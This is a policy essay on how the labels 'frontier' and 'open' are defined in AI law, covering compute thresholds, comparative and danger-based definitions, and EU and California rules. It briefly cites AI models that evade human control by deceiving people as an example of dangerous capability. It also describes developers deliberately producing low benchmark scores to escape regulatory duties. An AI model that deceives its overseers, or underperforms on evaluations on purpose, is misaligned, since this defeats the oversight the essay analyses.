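# "Frontier" and "open" as legal labels for AI models

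## How a label for an AI model comes to decide legal duties

"Frontier" and "open" are labels that companies, researchers and officials attach to AI models. A frontier model is at or near the most capable level of its time. An open model is one that its developer has, in some sense, given away. Both words began as loose descriptions and still have no agreed technical meaning, but they now affect companies' legal duties. A company whose model counts as frontier may have to publish safety plans and report accidents, while a company whose model counts as open may be exempt from documentation requirements that apply to its competitors.

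According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. Each statute has to define a legal category for a group of models that keeps changing. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes "frontier" as the name for whatever is state of the art at the moment, and in May 2026 listed seven such models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4. Such a list becomes more outdated with every release, and it provides no test for deciding which models belong on it.

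### Models, weights, compute and licences

Most of these laws start from a wider category, the foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues, introduced the term for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinctive tasks.

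The underlying definitions are also imprecise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper by Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges that breadth is hard to define and suggests calling data broad if it bears on many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large scrape of the web would meet that test, unlike a file of weather records. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reserves "foundation model" in its *Glossary* for systems with at least tens of billions of parameters and a potential for serious harm, but acknowledges that AI researchers use the term more widely.

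Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model, train it further, or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

People who download a model may use it only as the licence that comes with it allows. Some licences permit nearly everything, while others forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement from any company with more than a certain number of users. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a law firm's note, gives both restrictions as examples of terms that disqualify a model from counting as open source under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act.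 The term "open source" comes from software, where it describes a program that anyone may use, study, modify and share. People disagree about what it requires of a model, because a model also has training data and training code, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The total typically grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both. Laws state their compute thresholds as powers of ten. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26, ten times as high.

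### Two labels that pull apart

The label "frontier" usually adds legal duties, while "open" usually removes some. Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the AI Act exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risk of the most capable models.

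That last condition is there because one model can earn both labels. DeepSeek, whose V4 is on Sexton's list, is a Chinese company best known for publishing its weights. It also isn't obvious that openness should always reduce a developer's legal duties. Published weights let outside researchers examine a model and let poorer institutions build on it, but no one can withdraw the model's capabilities after release, which is a reason to test it more thoroughly beforehand. Current law mostly treats openness as grounds for leniency, so a company can gain from being labeled "open" and lose from being labeled "frontier".

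### Vagueness and misfit

A legal definition can fail in two ways. One is vagueness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in a classic example from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bars a car, but it is unclear whether it bars a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them.

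*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart's example was partly a reply to the American legal realists, who he thought had focused so much on hard appeal cases that they underrated how often the law is clear. The label "frontier" also has clear cases. OpenAI's best model is clearly a frontier model and a spam filter clearly is not, though the models in between are open to doubt. AI does produce unusually many of these borderline cases. Hart remarked that human invention keeps producing variants on the familiar, and AI companies routinely release new variants of their models. Because "frontier" means "near the best of its time", the models it clearly covers also change as the technology improves.

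*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The limit has almost no penumbra, since a driver breaks the law at 66 but not at 65. Yet driving at 70 on a dry, empty road may endanger no one, while driving at 60 in fog may kill someone. Lawmakers care about dangerous driving, but they used speed as a proxy because it is easy to measure. The rule's fault is misfit, meaning that what it covers is clear but doesn't match the danger it is meant to prevent.

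A rule is over-inclusive where it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive where it misses harmful conduct, and the same rule is often both. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after ten at night. Someone could still lawfully play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour trying to sleep. The ban may even encourage people to turn the volume up to 99.

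More careful drafting does not necessarily help. In a 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller imagined a railway station with a rule against sleeping there, and a passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train. The rule was aimed at people who might make the station their home, but the passenger is asleep, and no refinement of the word "sleeping" will change that. Fuller concluded that one can never tell what a rule covers without asking what it is for. Schauer disagrees, and I think he is right that the example troubles us only because the words already cover the passenger, whatever the rule's purpose. If so, vagueness and a poor fit between a rule's words and its purpose are separate faults, and fixing one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

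Like a speed limit, a compute threshold stands in for the risk it is meant to control. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. An efficient training run can leave a dangerous model below the threshold, and the public then bears the risk. A wasteful run can put a mediocre model above it. Maldonado calls the burden of over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models come nowhere near threatening a catastrophe.

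### Exact rules and general standards

Lawyers call a provision like the 65 mph limit a rule. The alternative is a standard, such as a law requiring drivers to go no faster than is reasonable. A standard can in principle fit every case, because a judge considers the fog and the traffic afterwards, but drivers cannot be sure beforehand what speed is legal. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to follow and apply.

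Whether a rule or a standard is better depends on the subject. Korobkin finds that rules suit disputes that are frequent and alike, and that standards suit those that are rare, varied or quick to change. Frontier AI seems to fit standards better, because it has only a handful of leading developers and its methods change quickly. But a large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer has good reason to want to know its legal position before spending the money.

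SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the aim of keeping "frontier model" for models actually at the frontier. The department must also consider how simple the test is, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These considerations favour a numerical threshold, but the aim of tracking the frontier is a reason to revise it often.

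The European Commission has tried to combine a rule with a standard. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, which is a standard. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) observe that this definition gives developers no specific criteria to check, and they supply a test. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines also make exceptions. They exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, although it passes the test, and include an unusually versatile model that fails it. These exceptions reduce the number of models the test misclassifies, but they bring back the question of how general a model must be. Korobkin describes the same effect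 in other areas of law, where a rule behaves more like a standard as it acquires more unpredictable exceptions.

### Statute, regulation and guidance

It also matters who wrote the definition. A legislature passes a statutory definition as part of an act, and ordinarily only the legislature can change it. A government agency issues a regulatory definition under power that a statute gives it, and this definition also binds companies but cannot override the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that agencies have more expertise than legislatures and can act faster. It adds that they can still be slow, because a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. Agency guidance is weaker than a statute or a regulation because it explains how the agency understands the law without making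 new law.

California's 10^26 figure is set by statute, so only the Legislature can change it, though the Department of Technology can recommend a change. The EU's Act sets the 10^25 figure but lets the European Commission amend it by delegated act, a binding measure that is the nearest European equivalent of an agency regulation. The 10^23 figure appears only in guidelines from the Commission, which states that they do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also says it will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. A company can therefore reject the 10^23 figure, but it must be prepared to defend its own reading of the Act against the Commission.

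In the United States, agencies' power to fill in vague statutes has recently become less certain. *Legal Considerations* illustrates this with a dispute about motors. A federal energy law covered "small electric motors" and defined them loosely. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that applied the term to motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under *Chevron* deference, the doctrine of the time.

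The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024). A court hearing the motor case today would probably choose the better reading itself, unless it found that Congress had given that choice to the department. If Congress wrote "frontier model" into a statute with a loose definition and did not expressly tell an agency to complete it, judges could end up deciding which models the term covers.

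### How companies respond to an unclear label

When a law leaves a term undefined, companies have to act before any court has ruled on what it means. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that some will do more than the law requires out of caution, while others will unintentionally do less and be punished for it. Undefined terms also harm the public by weakening protection and increasing litigation.

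It is hard to predict which error will be more common. Korobkin notes that people who dislike risk stay well clear of an uncertain line, as some drivers would drive very slowly under a "reasonable speed" law. But people also read ambiguity in their own favour. In one set of experiments, subjects who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A developer deciding whether its own model is "frontier" is in a similar position, and may sincerely conclude that it is not.

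A company may also choose its label to suit the law. If the law sets an exact training threshold, a developer can stop just short of it, but that means building a different model. When the label is vague, changing the description may be enough. Critics call one form of this practice open-washing, which means describing a model as open while withholding components or freedoms that the word implies. inno3's *Open source and AI* argues that the AI Act's definition of open source leaves room for open-washing, and cites Meta's Llama models, which anyone may call open because the weights are public, although the licence restricts what people can do with them.

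## "Frontier" defined by comparison with other models

Without a written test, a company can use the word "frontier" as loosely as "open". Governments, companies and researchers have written at least five tests for "frontier" since 2023. Two depend on how much harm a model could do. The other three compare a model with other models, so a model can gain or lose the label without changing.

### Definitions by danger

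*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, uses "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Its examples are models that let non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, spread disinformation tailored to each reader, make catastrophic cyberattacks possible, or evade human control by deceiving people.

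The word "could" matters because the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone has tested a new model. According to the paper, no model on the market in 2023 had reached this level of danger, but it advises regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models might. A model's rank among its rivals matters here only as a sign of possible danger.

The definition leaves out narrow systems, however dangerous. The paper mentions researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and got more than 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. That system is not "frontier" because it is not a foundation model, and the authors would rather deal with it through a more targeted law.

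President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned a similar idea into policy under the name "dual-use foundation model". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health. It also covered any model that someone could easily modify to perform that well. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The order told the Commerce Department to write detailed technical conditions and used a compute threshold in the meantime. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the order is no longer in force.

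Neither text names tests for whether a model is dangerous enough to count as "frontier". *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a regulator to apply. One remedy it considers is to have an expert agency keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but it warns that the agency might keep adding to the list over the years and eventually overburden developers.

### Definitions by rank

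Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, on 26 July 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), twenty days after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. The Forum needed a definition to decide which companies could join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". Either ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities can show this.

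The Forum deliberately made its definition wider than "state of the art" to admit more companies that could contribute to its work. Admitting one company too many does the Forum little harm, but a legal category that is too wide burdens every company it wrongly includes, so the Forum's wording is not an obvious choice for a statute.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including IBM, Samsung Electronics and Naver as well as OpenAI and Google, signed voluntary promises about safety testing. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The promises apply only to frontier AI. Read strictly, they commit a company to nothing concerning models that are less capable than the most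 advanced ones.

The EU's AI Act applies almost the same test without using the word "frontier". A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), which Rijo quotes, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Of the three comparisons, only this one is legally binding, and the Act has further provisions for applying it. *Legal Considerations* explains that the evaluation should use suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It then weighs seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

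The Act also presumes that a model above a compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. Maldonado points out that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones. Developers can avoid the strictest tier this way, so they have a reason to choose tests on which their models do poorly.

| Definition | Compared with | Who measures | Tests | When a model leaves |
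|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | A level of danger | Left open | None named | When society's defences, or its knowledge of the risks, improve |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A level of danger | Companies, under conditions set by the Commerce Department | None named | No provision |
| Frontier Model Forum | Models widely deployed for 12 months or more | Applicants for membership supply evidence | A range of benchmarks or high-risk assessments | When a better model has been widely deployed for 12 months |
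| Seoul commitments | The most advanced models | Each company, by implication | None named | When the most advanced models pull ahead |
| AI Act, Article 3(64) | The most advanced general-purpose models | The developer and the European Commission | Technical tools, including benchmarks | When it no longer matches the most advanced models |

Measurement is the least settled part of these definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says that applicants must prove that they can build frontier models or offer them at scale. The body that receives this proof has a board made up of representatives of existing members. The Seoul text does not name anyone who could tell a signatory that it had misclassified its own model.

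### Why danger and rank diverge

A definition by rank covers a roughly constant number of models, because there are always some at the top, while a definition by danger covers more models as more companies become able to build dangerous ones. Over time, more and more models will meet one definition but not the other.

Cyberattacks are one example. Sexton reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations, because the models were so good at finding ways into computer systems that defenders needed time to patch their software first. Once better models appear, those models will no longer match the most advanced ones and will fall outside the Seoul definition, even though they will be as good at breaking into computers as before. Patching does reduce the danger, and *Frontier AI Regulation* allows for a model to leave its category as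 society's defences improve. But there is no guarantee that patching will keep pace with the release of new models.

A law based on rank can also cover models that are not severely dangerous. If *Frontier AI Regulation* was right that no model on the market in 2023 was severely dangerous, such a law would still have covered the best models of that year. In the terms of the speed-limit example, rank is a proxy for danger that can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

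### The Forum's test and the Seoul test applied

The two tests give different answers for models that were recently the best. Three models illustrate this as of early December 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, an open-weight model, in the same week as GPT-5.5. Leading developers have released stronger models since then.

The Forum's test compares a model with those already in wide use by early December 2025. Sexton counted GPT-5.5 as state of the art in May 2026. If that is right, GPT-5.5 was better than anything available five months earlier, so it still passes. It will keep passing until the first better model has been in wide use for a year. Under the Seoul test, it stopped being a frontier model as soon as that better model existed.

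DeepSeek V4 is harder to classify. It is also on Sexton's list, but that list has no stated test and includes exactly one model from each of seven companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' examples of frontier models for March 2025 likewise include exactly one from each of eight companies, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 alongside OpenAI's o3. A strict ranking of models would probably not produce exactly one model per company, so both lists look more like surveys of the leading companies.

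Even without the list, one can calculate how far V4 could have trailed the leading models and still count as frontier. If a model on its release only equals the best model that was in wide use L months earlier, the older model joins the Forum's comparison group 12 − L months later, once it has been in wide use for a year. The newer model then no longer outperforms the whole group, so the Forum's label lasts for 12 − L months. V4 came out about seven and a half months before early December 2026, so it still qualifies if it trailed the leaders by less than about four and a half months. If it trailed them by six, it was a frontier model in the Forum's sense from April until October. The Seoul test, read strictly, requires a lag of zero.

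| Model | Released | Forum's test, December 2026 | Seoul test, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Only if it beats every other model more than a year old | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | April 2026 | Yes, if it trailed the leaders by less than about 4.5 months | No |

GPT-5 is now more than a year old and is itself part of the comparison group. At most one model in that group can outperform all the others, so nearly every model stops qualifying as frontier under the Forum's definition soon after its first year.

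If a company offers its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the spring of 2026, the model is not "widely deployed" and its twelve months do not begin. Older and weaker models then keep the label for longer, because the model that would have displaced them is not part of the comparison. It is unclear whether an open-weight model is widely deployed once anyone can download it, or only once many people use it.

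The Seoul text and the AI Act also leave unclear whether the comparison includes an unreleased model that is better than anything the company sells. The Seoul text refers to capabilities "present in" the most advanced models, which could include those of an unreleased model. The Act refers to capabilities "recorded in" them, which seems to require that somebody has measured the capabilities and kept the result, though the wording alone does not settle whether a private record is enough.

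### What relative definitions do well

Maldonado argues for a moving definition because efficient models, including those made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), can fall below a fixed compute threshold. A definition that refers to the most advanced models can still cover them and needs no amendment when methods improve. Sexton also wants definitions to be dynamic and, ideally, based on capability.

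A capability test can also use a fixed standard instead of a relative one. *Legal Considerations* describes the version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024. It covered models above a compute threshold, and also any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained at that threshold in 2024. Such a test covers efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, but it covers more models each year as more developers reach the 2024 level. The legislature later replaced the clause with a minimum training cost, and the governor vetoed the bill.

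A relative test keeps the category small, which matters if the duties are heavy and the regulator has few staff. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates models, to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in question and update it regularly. This would partly answer the objection about danger, since a model that led only in creative writing would not count as frontier. Officials would still have to decide whether a dangerous model should stop counting as frontier once better models are released.

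### The case against them

Timing is a serious difficulty because a developer can plan how much computing power it will use but cannot measure what a model can do until it has trained the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover a planned model, but concedes that no rigorous method exists for predicting dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments call for risk assessments before and during training "as appropriate", but a company cannot know at that stage whether its model will match the best models. A law based on capability can work well for duties that begin at release, such as publishing test results, but less well for duties that begin earlier, such as securing the weights during training.

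Benchmarks also rank models differently. The Forum's definition relies on "a range" of them but doesn't specify whether a model must score highest on all, on most or on average. If it must score highest on all, a single weak subject disqualifies it, and at times no model may qualify.

Defining the most advanced model as the one that beats each rival on most tests can also fail. For example, three models might rank, from best to worst, A, B, C in coding; B, C, A in biology; and C, A, B in mathematics. A then beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model qualifies as the most advanced even though every score is known. Averaging the scores would usually produce a winner, but which model wins depends on how much weight each test gets, and somebody has to choose the weights.

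Developers may also manipulate the test results. Where the label brings duties, a developer benefits from a low score, and it chooses which version of the model to submit and how hard to try to get good answers from it. The usual problem with benchmarks is inflated scores, because companies use them for advertising.

Defining "frontier" by comparison also makes a company's legal obligations depend on its rivals. A company may write a safety plan and hire people to carry it out, and then lose the obligation to do so when a competitor releases a new model. If the competitor withdraws that model, the obligation could return. The Forum's twelve-month delay reduces this problem, because a company can see a year ahead that its model will lose the label. A legislature could adopt the delay without the rest of the definition.

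The Forum's test would also give an odd result if progress stopped. A new model that only equalled the previous year's best model would not be "frontier", even if the two were the most capable models ever built. The Seoul test and the AI Act avoid this result because they include models that match the best.

### Defining "frontier" by how little anyone knows about a model

One reason to regulate the newest models is that nobody yet knows what they can do. *Legal Considerations* suggests writing this uncertainty into the definition through what it calls an epistemic element. The law would separate models that regulators understand from those they do not, and a model would leave the category once regulators became familiar with it.

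US chemicals law already works this way. The Toxic Substances Control Act bars companies from making a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new. A listed substance may still be poisonous, because the list shows only that regulators have dealt with it before.

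*Frontier AI Regulation* describes a related method. Regulators would identify the most capable model that tests have shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and the law would cover only models that developers expect to surpass it. Whenever a more capable model passed the tests, it would become the new threshold, and weaker models would no longer be covered. But the method works only if one can tell in advance which model is weaker. A model trained with less computing power may be more capable because it uses a better algorithm or better data, and these details are often trade secrets.

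The paper also quotes an earlier definition, under which a model is "frontier" if its abilities are close to or above the average of the most capable existing models and it differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A near-copy of a leading model would therefore not count, though regulators would have to decide which differences are trivial.

A model that regulators understand may still be dangerous. If they know it can help someone make a weapon, they have a reason to keep supervising it. The approach makes more sense alongside a rule about known dangers, and *Legal Considerations* presents it as a way to handle unknown risks separately. It would give developers a reason to let regulators study their models, since that is how a model would leave the category. But if companies release models faster than regulators can examine them, most new models would stay "frontier"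 until their successors replaced them.

### Objections to the word itself

Helfrich argues in *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024) that people should reject "frontier AI" because the phrase itself does harm. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe one such harm in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). They write that the idea of a frontier served as permission for land grabs, imperialism and exploitation in American history, and they fear that it could do the same for AI companies.

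A second complaint concerns who promoted the word. The blog Making Science Public (2023) records an exchange from the weeks before that year's UK AI Safety Summit. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda with risks that were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for evidence that OpenAI had coined it. Sanders and Schneier trace the phrase to 2018. Stilgoe's point about influence does not depend on who used the phrase first, since OpenAI staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and the company co-founded the Forum.

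Defenders of the term mostly answer that it is useful. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not focus on those models alone. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) adopts the Seoul definition, mentions Helfrich's criticism of the term in one sentence, and keeps using it. Neither addresses the charge that the metaphor encourages recklessness.

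*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, partly agrees with the critics. It holds that terms can shape policy and affect how well laws work, so people are right to contest them. Lawmakers don't need the term "frontier", however. The AI Act refers to "systemic risk" and Executive Order 14110 referred to "dual-use" models, and both reached much the same systems, so a new name would not by itself change which models a law covers. A new name also would not satisfy Stilgoe, who complains that governments concentrate on the most advanced models and neglect the harms that people already worry about.

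## "Frontier" defined by the computing power used in training

Legislators in Europe and the United States use training compute as a threshold largely because developers can estimate it before training a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is 10^26.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives four reasons for using compute, taken from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024): compute tends to rise with capability and risk, it can be quantified, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because a company that could never afford such a large training run knows without legal advice that the law does not apply to it.

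The link between training computation and capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that performance improves predictably with more computation and data. But scaling laws describe performance in general and do not predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

Outside checking is possible but so far mostly not done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it reviews rely on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate, or that a company has disclosed all its training runs.

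### How to estimate training compute

For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

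Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than two-fifths of California's. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law does not class it as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

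The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters used on each token to reflect the operations performed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion would incorrectly give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

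The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 limit the formula to certain large dense models and let developers calculate training compute from their hardware instead. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

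Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. So even a numerical threshold leaves a narrow band of doubtful cases.

### Where the three thresholds came from

The figure of 10^26 entered US policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the order used the figure to decide who had to report to the government. The Commerce Department also used it in a 2025 framework for controlling exports of model weights, and state legislators continued to use it after the order ended, in frontier laws including California's SB 53.

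The EU wrote its lower figure, 10^25, into Article 51 of the AI Act. At the end of 2024, about two dozen models were above 10^25 and probably none was above 10^26, so the EU's threshold covered models already in use, while the American one was for future models.

The Commission set the lowest figure, the guidelines' 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, starting from a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble. The recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight models of around that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its original examples, research models from universities and non-profits, were not typical of what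 the Act should cover.

These eight examples also show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the Commission's threshold of 10^23, while another with only 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold misclassifies both models if the recital's billion parameters are the true mark of generality, but it may be the better test if training data matters as much as size.

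### A presumption in Europe and a fixed line in California

Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which the developer can rebut with evidence. California has no such procedure, so whether a foundation model is a frontier model depends only on the 10^26 threshold.

The European Commission expects a developer to estimate the total computation used in training before starting a model's large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total in case it passes the threshold.

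With the notification, the developer may argue that its model does not belong in the strictest tier. To show that the model lags behind the most advanced ones, it can submit benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission wants evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, which will be harder to provide the further the model is over the threshold. Arguments based on safeguards do not work, since the Commission considers that a model made safe only by its developer's precautions still poses systemic risk.

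Filing an objection does not suspend the developer's duties, which apply as soon as the model meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties end at that point, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate the model later, on other grounds.

So the European threshold still leads to a comparison with other models, in which benchmarks are hard to choose and developers benefit from low scores. The comparison also favours old models. Llama 3.1 405B is far over the threshold, but developers have since released much stronger models. The Commission considers whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If Meta may wait until then to notify, its model will be three years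 old, and Meta should easily be able to show that others are more advanced.

No successful rebuttal was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission also appears not to have published a list of the models it regards as posing systemic risk, although Article 52(6) of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces, requires it to publish one and keep it up to date. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, but it could name the models without revealing how much compute each one took.

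The Commission must already have a working view of who belongs on the list. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. More than thirty companies received questions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, but the Commission did not name them all. Without a published list, a business that builds on a model has to ask the developer or guess which tier the model is in.

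### What developers have to count

The formula C ≈ 6ND covers a single pass of training on a known set of data, but companies do more than this to develop a model. They pre-train it, fine-tune it on selected examples, improve it by reinforcement learning, generate artificial training data, and abandon attempts that go wrong. A model near a threshold may be above or below it depending on which of these steps count.

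California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is wider and covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

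The Commission's rules for counting compute are less clear about reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers can take more compute than adjusting the weights. The rules do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule and their treatment of discarded samples both suggest that the compute used to produce the answers counts. They expressly exclude the compute used to train the scoring model.

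The Commission also excludes work that improves a model only through what people learn from it. This exclusion seems to cover most failed runs. Suppose that a company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a run, abandons it, and then trains a new model from scratch with a better method and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the second run counts, so the new model stays under the European threshold. If the company had continued from the partly trained weights, it would have had to add the two figures, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 would have exceeded the threshold.

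Casper and colleagues would count both runs in either case. Their seven principles treat the whole development project as the thing to measure:

- Count all the compute and technical costs of the project, including discarded versions.
- Leave out open models and data that the developer got free from others.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
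- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
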